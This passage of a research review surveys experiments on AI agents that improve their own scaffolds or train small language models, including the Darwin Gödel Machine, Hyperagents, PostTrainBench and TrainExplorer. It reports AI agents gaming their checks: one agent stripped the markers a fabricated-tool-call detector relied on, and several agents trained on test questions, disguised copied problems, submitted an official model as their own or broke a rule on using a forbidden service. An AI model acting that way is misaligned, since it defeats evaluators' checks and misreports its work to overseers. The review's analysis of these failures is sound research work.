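Flaws found later in the benchmark also make the SWE-bench scores less reliable. OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 because it judged that a correct fix could pass their tests. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates the benchmark as flawed. These flaws affect comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model less than comparisons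 between models, since both scaffolds face the same bad tests and can draw on the same memorised answers. But a better scaffold could score higher partly by helping the model use a fix it had already seen.

### Using more evidence, or no scores at all

The later Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform rather than by their own scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule but changes the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems base each edit on one failure on one task, although the archive holds records of many agents attempting many tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also base an edit on a comparison of one agent's attempts at two different tasks, or of two agents' attempts at the same task.

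Suppose an agent fails two unrelated tasks without running the project's tests either time. It's hard to tell from one failure whether skipping the tests mattered. The second failure makes it a more likely cause, and so does a distantly related agent that ran the tests and succeeded.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and 200 task evaluations, the Mendel system improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks. The Huxley system reached 77.9% with the same budget. The Mendel system reached 79.7% without the comparison across tasks and 74.6% without the comparison between agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel system scored 78.3% and the Huxley system 73.3%, a difference of only three tasks out of 60. Liu and colleagues say that cost limited how many independent runs they could do, so the larger Polyglot difference is much better evidence than the SWE-bench one.

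The Polyglot result is also relevant to the ceiling argument. With a better scaffold, the same weights went from solving about half the tasks to solving nearly all of them, so the first score was a poor measure of what the model could do.

By contrast, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed the benchmark from the self-improvement loop. Their system, ELITE, looks for weaknesses in the current agent's code, proposes seven improvements and builds a separate version of the agent for each. It then reads the seven versions, works out which changes fit together and writes those into a single new agent. In one case it combined a change that let the agent read a program's complete output with another that reported whether the program had exited with an error.

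The new agent replaces the old one if it passes basic checks, such as starting and calling its tools correctly. No agent attempts a benchmark task until the process is over. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE still raised the score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin system reached 86.7% and the Huxley system 88.3%, each after about 800 task evaluations. An ELITE run took about five hours and cost $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin system. Without the basic checks, ELITE's final score was 59.4%, slightly below where it started.

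This result is relevant to the worry that trial and error is too expensive for frontier training recipes, because it suggests that a model can pick out good scaffold changes by reading them, with hardly any trials. It isn't clear that this would work for training, though. A reader can see in the code that a tool now reports errors, but it is much harder to tell from a training script how capable the resulting model will be.

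### Gains on other benchmarks and models

The first of the six steps requires the gains to hold beyond the benchmarks used in the search. To test this, several groups froze their improved agents and ran them on other benchmarks. All figures below are percentage-point changes from the starting agent.

| System | Benchmark that guided the search | Gain there | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, original paper | SWE-bench Verified | +30.0 | Polyglot +14.7 |
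| Darwin, original paper | Polyglot | +16.5 | SWE-bench Verified +4.5 |
| Darwin, run by Ren and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | +26.7 | SWE-bench Verified −0.7, Polyglot −1.3 |
| Huxley, run by Ren and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | +28.3 | SWE-bench Verified +1.3, Polyglot +0.7 |
| Huxley, run by Liu and colleagues | Polyglot | +27.1 | SWE-bench Pro −3.4, SWE-bench Multilingual +1.6 |
| Mendel | Polyglot | +42.4 | SWE-bench Pro +10.0, SWE-bench Multilingual +13.3 |
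| ELITE | None | – | SWE-bench Pro +25.6, SWE-bench Verified +9.3, Polyglot +5.3 |

In every search guided by scores, the gain on other benchmarks was less than half the gain on the benchmark used for the search, and in three cases it was close to zero or negative. The figures near zero are within the noise, because one task in 60 is worth 1.7 points. Both later groups were testing rivals to their own systems, so the low scores they report for those rivals warrant some caution.

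Overfitting explains at most part of the difference. ELITE never saw a SWE-bench Pro score and gained almost as much there as the systems that did, so much of those systems' improvement must reflect real weaknesses in the starting scaffold that SWE-bench Pro exposes. Selection by score seems to have lowered their performance on the other benchmarks. The result of a variant of ELITE that tested its seven versions on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best one is consistent with this. In a single run, it reached 91.7% on Pro but did worse than ordinary ELITE on both other benchmarks.

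How much a better scaffold can help also depends on the model. The original Darwin system ran on a model that solved only 20% of the Verified tasks with the crude starting scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64% of a Verified subset with essentially the same scaffold, so there were fewer failures for a better scaffold to fix.

Improved scaffolds can also help models that took no part in the search. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench scaffold to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% with the starting scaffold to 59.5%. With o3-mini it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. Their Polyglot scaffold helped much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three tasks out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but differences this small are very weak evidence. The scaffold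 that the Mendel system evolved on SWE-bench Verified produced a larger gain, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0% on the same 60 tasks.

The Darwin system also searched using only the Python exercises in Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as one developed using all of them. So at least some of the improvements these agents find are general, just as a text-editing tool is useful in any language.

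A large gain may depend as much on the starting scaffold as on the search. Ren and colleagues analyzed one ELITE run in which the starting scaffold scored 60.0%. Of the seven versions built before the first accepted update, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh was broken. The first accepted update reached 81.7%, and four more raised the score to 86.7%. More than four-fifths of the gain therefore came before an improved agent had made any of the improvements.

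A harder test is to improve a scaffold that people already use, such as the open-source agent mini-swe-agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, ten rounds of ELITE raised the agent's SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%, and its Verified and Polyglot scores by 8 and 6 points. This was one run on small sets of tasks, but it suggests that scaffold search can still help when both the model and the scaffold are already good. Together, these experiments support the first step for coding, though the lasting gains are usually much smaller than the headline figures, and some systems have almost none.

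### An improver that can edit itself

In the Darwin system, people wrote the instructions that tell o1 how to find improvements, and no agent could change them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made these instructions editable too in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent is part of the program, so it can also rewrite how it looks for improvements. Both agents start out very simple, and the task agent is just a single call to a model.

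The researchers ran the system on two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a machine-learning paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. After 100 iterations, the median score on held-out test tasks had risen from 0.0 to 0.710 for the papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 for the robot. A Darwin system whose instructions the researchers had rewritten for these jobs reached 0.590 and 0.348. Over five runs, the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant. The editable improver therefore did about as well as one that people had adapted by hand, which is useful but isn't evidence that it did better.

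One hyperagent wrote itself a performance tracker that compares the average of recent scores with that of earlier ones. Another addition was a memory that stores conclusions as well as numbers. In one entry, the agent noted that generation 55 had judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether an improver that had got better in one field would also be better in another. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how far the best one beat the starting agent on test tasks. The median gains were as follows:

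| What the researchers transferred | Gain in 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original meta agent and task agent) | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is very close to the swap test that Chen and colleagues describe. With the same starting task agent and the same number of iterations, the evolved improver gained 0.620 and the original gained nothing. The evolved improver was clearly better at improving agents in a field it had never worked in.

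It's hard to say how much better the improved meta agent is, because the original was so poor. The starting task agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and in most runs the original meta agent failed to fix even that in 50 attempts. The test therefore compares an improver that works with one that barely works, and doesn't show whether a working improver would keep getting better.

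Another of their experiments suggests that the advantage fades. The researchers ran the whole system for 200 iterations on the grading job, with the meta agent free to change. It reached 0.640 starting from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 starting from scratch, a difference that was not significant. Earlier learning gave the system a head start, but there's little sign that it led to a better final result. When the researchers started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. As with mini-swe-agent, the system made a modest gain from a good starting point. The paper says that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

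### Instructions, skills and memory

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an Alibaba system that improves by changing only its instructions, skills and memory, leaving its model and control code alone. They designed it for fields such as law, where the agent has to know a particular collection of documents and there's often no automatic test for a correct answer.

Recursa first reads the documents, writes summaries that link to the sources, and sets itself practice questions. It then works through training tasks in batches. After each batch, it looks at the failures, tries to separate real mistakes from ambiguous feedback, and edits its instructions and skills. It keeps an edit only if the edit fixes some failures without breaking a sample of tasks it had already passed. For large jobs, several learners work in parallel, and a parent learner merges their edits and records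 what it has learned about the process.

This check matters because advice that an agent writes for itself after one failure can easily mislead it on a different kind of task. If nothing tests the advice, the agent keeps following it. An agent that keeps rewriting its own notes can therefore end up performing worse than it would with no notes.

On a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, Recursa raised the share of held-out tasks on which an answer passed every check. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the share rose by 25 points, to 55.0%, and with Qwen3.8-Flash it rose by 11 points, to 46.0%. Each model did its own learning, without guidance from a stronger one. These gains are good evidence for the first step outside coding, although the training and test tasks come from the same field. Part of the improvement presumably comes from information in the documents rather than from better methods.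 Zhu and colleagues found that reading the documents mainly made each attempt more efficient, whereas practice on tasks let the system complete substantially more of them.

### Faked tests and a disabled detector

A loop that selects agents by score will also select changes that raise the score without improving the agent. The best-documented case, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, began with a fault in the model. Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text when its input grew very long. In one log it wrote that six tests had passed, although nothing had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the false log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent carried on as if its changes had passed.

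The researchers made fixing this fault a new objective for the system. To detect invented tool calls, they had the scaffold put special markers around the record of every real one. If the model wrote these markers itself, it was imitating a tool call, and a detector lowered the agent's score. The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

In 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its line of agents had tried fixes such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers that the detector looked for from the log. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing, even though the model was still inventing tool calls. Comments in the new code describe the change as a switch to a structured format. We can't tell whether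 the model meant to defeat the detector, but selection would have favoured the change either way. Zhang and colleagues also found that this sort of cheating was more common when they did not hide the detector's code.

Cheating could in principle explain some of the main results too. When o1 proposed improvements, it could see the hidden tests for the failed task, so it might have suggested features that contained the answers. The researchers looked through the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The gains on other benchmarks would also be hard to explain by cheating.

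Sakana AI says the sabotage was easy to find because every change was recorded. That works when the change is a few dozen lines of code that a person can read. If an agent trained a new model instead, the change would be billions of numbers, and people would have to test the model's behaviour to find any cheating.

### Coding skill and skill at self-improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine counts as recursive only if an agent that scores better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption and argue that it holds because modifying the agent is itself a coding task.

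The assumption holds up fairly well for carrying out a change. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes. This makes sense because an agent that can replace one line is less likely to break a file than one that has to rewrite the whole file.

The link between skill at tasks and skill at self-improvement is much weaker when it comes to deciding what to change. In the Darwin system, o1 made those decisions using instructions that people had written, so rising benchmark scores didn't show that the agents could make them. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the system on paper review and robot rewards with its coding instructions unchanged, its median score was 0.0 on both. New instructions for each task raised the scores to 0.590 and 0.348, so people had been supplying a large part of the skill. The resulting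 agents then failed to make any improvements when they were moved to olympiad grading. In the transfer experiments with hyperagents, transferring only the task agent helped much less than transferring only the meta agent. The two should have helped about equally if skill at tasks and skill at improvement were the same.

An agent's ability to direct its own improvement also seems to depend on the model. The self-designed process that Xue and Yang tested beat prescribed ones only when the model was strong, so an editable improver may be a handicap until the model is good enough to use it. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model better at coding but weaker at general reasoning could be worse at improving itself, though they haven't tested this. If they're right, a coding benchmark could rank two models in the wrong order for self-improvement.

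Xue and Yang's finding suggests that scaffold improvement works better with better models. It does not support the successor claim, which requires better scaffolds to produce better models.

### How close this comes to machine-learning research

The second step requires the improved agents to be better at machine-learning research, and these experiments hardly test that. An agent that edits files reliably and notices when a program has failed should waste fewer training runs, but neither SWE-bench nor Polyglot requires it to choose between experiments or judge whether a small difference in results is real.

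The robot task in *Hyperagents* comes closest to having an agent train a successor model. The agent writes a reward function, a standard reinforcement-learning program uses it to train a simulated four-legged robot, and the score depends on how well the robot then behaves. During the improvement process, the robot had to walk forward. In the held-out test, it had to raise its body as high as possible, so the agent needed to write a different reward function. The improved agents' reward functions nearly always taught the robot to jump, whereas those from the hand-adapted Darwin system often left it standing tall. The improved agents' median score was 0.372, a little higher than the 0.348 for a reward function based only on height.

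This is a small piece of real machine-learning work, and the improvement carried over to a new goal. But some of the improvement was basic. The starting agent usually wrote reward functions that failed to compile or didn't produce useful behaviour, and the system learned, among other things, which variables the simulator accepts. People had already built the simulator, chosen the training algorithm and decided what to measure.

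The hyperagents' notes on their own progress are arguably closer to research than the tasks were. In them, the hyperagents compared results across versions, explained a failure as an over-correction and planned the next attempt, roughly as a researcher does in a laboratory notebook. However, an attempt that made the paper reviews worse used up only one iteration out of a hundred, a much smaller loss than a failed training run for a foundation model.

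## Experiments in which agents train small language models

In the robot task, the agent wrote only a reward function, and people had prepared the rest of the training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents nearly all of the training work. Each agent had ten hours to train a small base model to do well on a particular test, using whatever data and methods it could find. Other groups have since built scaffolds specifically for this benchmark, so we can compare the gains from a better scaffold with the gains from a better model.

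### Ten hours on one GPU

There are four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights: two from the Qwen3 family, one called SmolLM3 and one called Gemma 3. The agent trains each of them for one of seven benchmarks at a time, which makes 28 combinations:

- GSM8K: school arithmetic problems
- AIME 2025: competition mathematics
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions
- HumanEval: short Python functions
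- BFCL: calls to software functions, with exactly the right arguments
- ArenaHard-Writing: creative writing
- HealthBench-Easy: conversations about health

The agent gets internet access and one H100 GPU, a chip that companies use for AI training, but no starter code, data or settings. It can run the benchmark as often as it likes to check its progress. It may not train on the test questions, change the test program or submit a model that it didn't train from the base model provided.

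In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma for HumanEval. The base model solved none of 20 sampled problems. The agent found a public collection of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove HumanEval problems from it, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, but the new model failed to load because a configuration file was missing. After the agent downloaded the file, the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and another round of training raised this to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model calls.

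Most of that work was ordinary software engineering, so a better coding scaffold could plausibly help. But the agent's biggest mistake was in planning. It spent more than half its time on a job that could never have finished.

### What the score means

The benchmarks leave very different amounts of room for improvement, so Rank and colleagues weight them. For each benchmark i, let Bᵢ be the average score of the four base models and Iᵢ the average score of the official instruction-tuned versions, which the models' own developers post-trained. The weight is

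wᵢ = 1 / (Iᵢ − Bᵢ)

divided by the sum of all seven weights so that they add up to 1. An agent's overall score is the weighted average of its seven benchmark scores. On BFCL the official models are 83.5 points ahead of the base models, and on AIME only 27.5, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much.

On this scale the base models score 7.53 and the official models 51.14, a gap of 43.61 points. The share of the gap that an agent closes is

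(score − 7.53) / 43.61

With these weights, this share equals the simple average of the shares of the gap that the agent closes on the seven benchmarks. An agent that matched the official models on three benchmarks and closed none of the gap on the other four would close three-sevenths of the overall gap, or 43%.

### The first results

The best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 23.2, which closes 36% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9.

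Part of the gap is easy to close, though. Base models often fail these tests because they don't give their answers in the expected format. When Rank and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format, the base models scored 18.1. That closes 24% of the gap without changing any weights, and most of the agents in the paper scored lower. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach around 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. The early scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can teach a model much beyond those two skills.

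Agents beat the official models in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma to 89% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. The agents had ten hours on one GPU, while official post-training can take thousands of GPU hours. But the agent training Gemma only had to improve function calling, even if the model's other abilities got worse, whereas Google was training a general assistant.

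### Training on the test

The BFCL result also calls for caution because the public copy of BFCL labels its test questions as a training set, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them, doing so with three of the four base models. A separate AI agent judges each run by reading its code, and any run it flags gets the base model's score. The 89% presumably comes from a run that the judge cleared, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can wrongly clear or wrongly flag a run.

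A later audit of newly added agents found 23 violations by five of them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all of GPQA and repeated it ten times so that the model would memorise it. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted the official Qwen model. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to write training data. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used the service for this anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

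They also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, but the evidence for this is weak. Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most violations (12 in 84 runs), but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no violations. The problem persists in newer models. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Opus 4.6 for the experiments in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very uneven results in preliminary runs or contaminated the training data, for example with test questions.

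### One model in two scaffolds

*TrainExplorer* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison of scaffolds. The developers built the TrainExplorer scaffold on top of Claude Code and ran it on GLM-5.2, so we can compare it with plain Claude Code running the same model.

TrainExplorer addresses ordinary agents' tendency to stick with the first training method they think of and to change several things at once. For example, an agent might add step-by-step reasoning to its training examples and, in the same run, start packing several examples into each training sequence. If the score goes up, the agent can't tell which change helped.

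A TrainExplorer run starts with a planning agent, which searches a library of more than 300 research papers and picks methods that suit the task and the ten-hour limit. Three other agents then work in a loop. The first picks an earlier training pipeline and proposes a change to a single component of the data or the training. The second writes the code and runs it. The third compares the new model's answers with those of the earlier one and records what the change seems to have done.

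With GLM-5.2, Claude Code scores 31.70, closing 55% of the gap, and TrainExplorer scores 39.02, closing 72%. Both scores are well above the 18.1 that base models reach with worked examples, so the agents are now teaching the models more than formatting. On GSM8K, for instance, base models with worked examples score 45.0%, while TrainExplorer's models score 78.5%.

Nearly half of the 7.32-point difference comes from BFCL, where Claude Code averaged 94% with the smallest base model but only 31–35% with the other three. Those three averages would result if one run in three succeeded and the other two got the base model's score, which is given to runs that break the rules or produce no usable model. If so, the scaffold's biggest single benefit was fewer failed runs. TrainExplorer's advantage on the other six benchmarks together is worth about 4.0 points.

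Two features of the comparison may also favor TrainExplorer. First, the paper takes its scores for general-purpose agents from PostTrainBench's published results, apparently including the 31.70, so the two scaffolds may not have run under identical conditions. Second, TrainExplorer submits whichever model scored highest on the benchmark during the search. The developers tested that model three more times, which reduces random variation, but they used the same questions that guided the choice. General-purpose agents can check their scores too, but a system that tries more candidates benefits more from picking the best.

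The developers also removed the two main features one at a time, using only the smallest base model:

| Version, with GLM-5.2 and Qwen3-1.7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 33.03 |
| TrainExplorer without planning from papers | 32.51 |
| TrainExplorer without the one-change rule | 34.22 |
| Full TrainExplorer | 37.77 |

Without the papers, TrainExplorer does no better than plain Claude Code, even though it still has its specialised agents, its records and its one-change rule. With the papers but without the rule, it gains only about a point. For this base model, nearly all of the benefit depends on having both the papers and the rule. Differences of about a point mean little, because AIME has only 30 problems and a few lucky answers can change the score.

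### Scaffolds that people wrote for training

Three other scaffolds for PostTrainBench show how much people can contribute in advance. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the working habits of experienced engineers into instructions and scripts. For example, the agent must read the benchmark's test code before choosing a data format, and make a small trial run before a full one. It must use a particular training program, and after each test it looks at 15 random answers and decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the formatting. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, AutoTrainess raised the score from 23.21 to 26.94.

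Yu and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, using one of the larger base models. The full system scored 32.6 on that model and plain Codex scored 26.7. The score fell to 29.1 without the data instructions, 24.1 without logging and planning, 24.0 without the evaluation instructions and 20.2 without the training instructions. The last three scores are lower than that of plain Codex, which had none of the instructions. The four losses add up to 33 points, but the whole system gained only 5.9 over plain Codex, so the losses don't measure each part's separate contribution.

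*ANDES* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) focused on training data. Models trained by GLM-4.7, a predecessor of GLM-5.2, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode scored 7.48, slightly less than the untrained base models. A scaffold with basic tools and a helper that monitors training raised the score to 21.56. Adding ANDES, a tool that writes training examples on request, raised it to 33.39. The agent describes an ability to improve, and ANDES has language models write questions set in a wide range of situations, answer them and revise the answers. ANDES then reports how repetitive the results are, so that the agent can adjust its next request.

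Part of that last gain may come from the models that wrote the examples rather than from the agent. A small model trained on a larger model's answers picks up some of the larger model's skill, a process called distillation.

The last of the three is Meta-Train, a baseline that TrainExplorer's developers adapted from an existing method. The agent proposes a training pipeline, runs it, and reviews the code, logs and scores of earlier attempts before proposing the next. It scored 32.86 with GLM-5.2, about a point more than plain Claude Code. This loop seems to add little by itself, though a version built by the developers of a competing system may understate how well the method can perform.

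### Scaffold or model

The table compares changes of scaffold with changes of model.

| What stayed the same | What changed | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code → TrainExplorer | 31.70 | 39.02 | 7.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code → Meta-Train | 31.70 | 32.86 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex → AutoTrainess in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenCode → AutoTrainess in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 | 7.45 |
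| GLM-4.7 | OpenCode → basic scaffold by Zhao and colleagues | 7.48 | 21.56 | 14.08 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenCode → Codex | 7.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.00 | 36.23 | 17.23 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 → Opus 4.8 | 28.56 | 32.90 | 4.34 |

Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol within Codex increased the share of the gap closed from 26% to 66%. GPT-5.5 scored 27.23, between the two, so each new version added 8 or 9 points. Replacing Claude Code with TrainExplorer added slightly less than one new model version did. Excluding BFCL, where both comparisons may partly reflect failed runs, changing the model added about 11.9 points and changing the scaffold added 4.0.

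A good scaffold can make up for a weaker model. GLM-5.2 scored well below Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran in an ordinary scaffold, but beat it by 2.79 points when it ran in TrainExplorer. The largest gains from better scaffolds came where the original combination of model and scaffold hardly worked, such as GLM-4.7 in OpenCode. AutoTrainess also helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash about twice as much as it helped GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold. In the coding experiments, too, a better scaffold helped less when the model was already good.

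The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. GPT-5.4 in plain Codex appears as 19.00 in one row and 23.21 in another because Yu and colleagues ran their own baseline, on a different type of GPU. These two measurements of roughly the same agent differ by 4.21 points, which is more than AutoTrainess's like-for-like gain of 3.73. Measured against the lower score, AutoTrainess's gain would be 7.94 points.

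How much of the performance comes from the scaffold and how much from the model depends on which scaffolds and models we compare. But the evidence is clear that scaffolds matter when agents train models as well as when they fix bugs.

### Agents rarely change their approach

Machine-learning research also requires deciding which approach to spend the remaining time on, and agents are much worse at this than at carrying out an approach. Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They distinguished changes of strategy (a different training algorithm, source of data or sequence of training stages) from adjustments within a strategy, such as a new learning rate. Agents changed strategy between one trained model and the next only 2.1% of the time. The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started by updating all the weights on example answers,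 and Codex by training a small set of added weights, whatever the benchmark.

Lim and colleagues describe the agents as reliable at carrying out training. This slightly overstates their reliability, since only 900 of the 1,338 runs started any training that the researchers could verify.

They then built a scaffold to test whether agents simply lacked experience. It gave Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of advice from the documentation of training software, and a second agent to diagnose the models it trained. On three benchmarks and one base model, the share of the gap closed rose from 48.6% to 75.1%. This figure uses unweighted scores, so it isn't comparable with TrainExplorer's 72%. The gain is large, but the agent also used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

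The agent still didn't reconsider its strategy. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggested adjustments but none of its 21 suggestions for a different strategy. On HumanEval, it recorded that training on example answers had stopped helping and wrote a script for reinforcement learning, but never ran it.

In another test, the researchers went back to a point partway through a finished run and told the agent to switch to a strategy they named. It then beat its own original continuation on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked it to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time. The agent could therefore carry out a better strategy that it wasn't choosing on its own. But the researchers chose both the moment and the alternative, and tried this on only one run per benchmark, so the test doesn't show how often switching improves results.

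TrainExplorer makes some progress in trying different methods. By its developers' count, it changed its training objective or data source between 37.5% of consecutive training runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. But it chooses from a list of methods that the planning agent takes from human papers, and its rules require it to consider that list throughout the run, so people still supply much of the judgement about which methods are worth trying.

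### Small experiments in pre-training

PostTrainBench starts from pre-trained models. Agents have also worked on pre-training, though with very small models. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a language model on a single GPU. The agent makes a change, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model gets better at predicting text it wasn't trained on.

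According to the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agent ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, Karpathy's small training program, and found about 20 changes that transferred. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Each trial lasted only minutes, so the improvements apparently held up in much longer training runs. Even these runs are far smaller than a frontier run, and a change that speeds up the training of a tiny model may not help with a large one.

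Prime Intellect extended the same kind of loop to 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline, according to the same post. The post omits what the company measured and how large the margin was, so the result is hard to weigh. Rank and colleagues mention an older benchmark, from 2025, that was also based on training GPT-2 faster. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had achieved.

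Autoresearch works even though only about 3% of its experiments produced a lasting improvement, because a failed experiment takes only a few minutes on one GPU. A laboratory couldn't search this way with full-scale training runs of frontier models, but it could test changes on small models and use only the best ones in its large run. This would depend on the changes still working at a much larger scale.

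### Why the trained models are not successors

These experiments satisfy step 3 because agents can run training that improves some model. The agents need little help during the run, and their best scores are far higher than formatting alone could explain.

A successor has to be more capable overall than the model that trained it, and the small models trained in these experiments are far less capable. GLM-5.2 can plan experiments and debug training code for ten hours, but the best models it produced average 11% on AIME and fall short of the official versions of the same small models. Even if an agent closed that gap, it would only have matched the official versions.

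The trained models also could not take over as trainers. Yu and colleagues found that AutoTrainess performed poorly when run on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about nine times as many weights as the largest model in PostTrainBench. A 4-billion-weight model trained for ten hours to call functions would presumably do much worse. The repeated improvement that step 5 requires would therefore stop after one round.

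Training a weaker model is also easier than training a successor because the agent is more capable than the model it trains and can write examples for it to learn from. When Opus 4.5 trained Gemma for HealthBench, it wrote some of the practice questions about symptoms and their answers. An agent that trains its own successor has no stronger model to copy from unless someone provides one, so the additional ability has to come from another source, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, new data or a larger training run. PostTrainBench allows such methods but doesn't require them.

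### Better scaffolds, but not self-made ones

The evidence on step 2 is more mixed. It shows that a better scaffold can make a fixed model considerably better at post-training, which is part of what the step requires. But step 2 concerns gains an agent makes by improving its own scaffold, and people designed all the specialised scaffolds here, so these experiments compare one human-written Σ with another. None of them tests whether (θ, Σ′) trains models better than (θ, Σ) when the agent itself has changed Σ to Σ′.

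TrainExplorer's agents learn during a run by recording lessons and using them in later experiments. The system searches for a better way to train the small model, while its own roles, rules and library stay as its developers made them. Autoresearch runs a loop much like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it improves the code that trains another model rather than the agent's own code.

Agents might be able to write scaffolds like these. Many of AutoTrainess's rules, such as doing a small trial run first, are lessons an agent might learn from a failure like the six-hour job that timed out. The library in TrainExplorer would be harder to replace, because it contains the results of experiments that human researchers ran over many years.

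A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could run two scaffolds on PostTrainBench, one that an agent had improved on coding tasks and the original it started from, with the same model and the same ten-hour limit. At the prices Rank and colleagues report, a full set of 28 runs costs up to about $840 in GPU time, plus between under $35 and about $910 for use of the agent's model. If the improved scaffold trained better models, that would be the first evidence connecting the claim about scaffolds to model training. If it were better only at fixing bugs, the gains would have stopped at step 1.

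## Experiments that change both the scaffold and the weights

In PostTrainBench, an agent trains a small model that it will never run on. Several systems from 2026 come closer to a self-improvement loop. Some train a model while agents revise the surrounding code or plans, and one edits a scaffold so that the scaffold's output can serve as training data. In two experiments from November, language models edited weights directly, without training.

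What matters for step 5 is whether the improved model then helps to make the next improvement.

### An agent that can rewrite code or start training

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe a system that the company Hexo Labs built around two models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempts the task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the first scaffold and then acts as the Feedback-Agent, which decides what to change. Each step goes as follows:

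1. The task agent runs in a sandbox, and the system records every prompt, answer, tool call and result.
2. The Feedback-Agent reads this record, the scaffold's code and the score.
3. It either rewrites the scaffold and leaves the weights alone, or starts a round of reinforcement learning and leaves the scaffold alone.
4. The task agent tries again.

During reinforcement learning, gpt-oss-120b makes many attempts, a fixed program called the verifier scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training changes only a small set of weights added to the model. The Feedback-Agent also picks the training algorithm. For example, when most attempts at writing a GPU program failed or ran slowly, it chose a method that learns mainly from the few good attempts.

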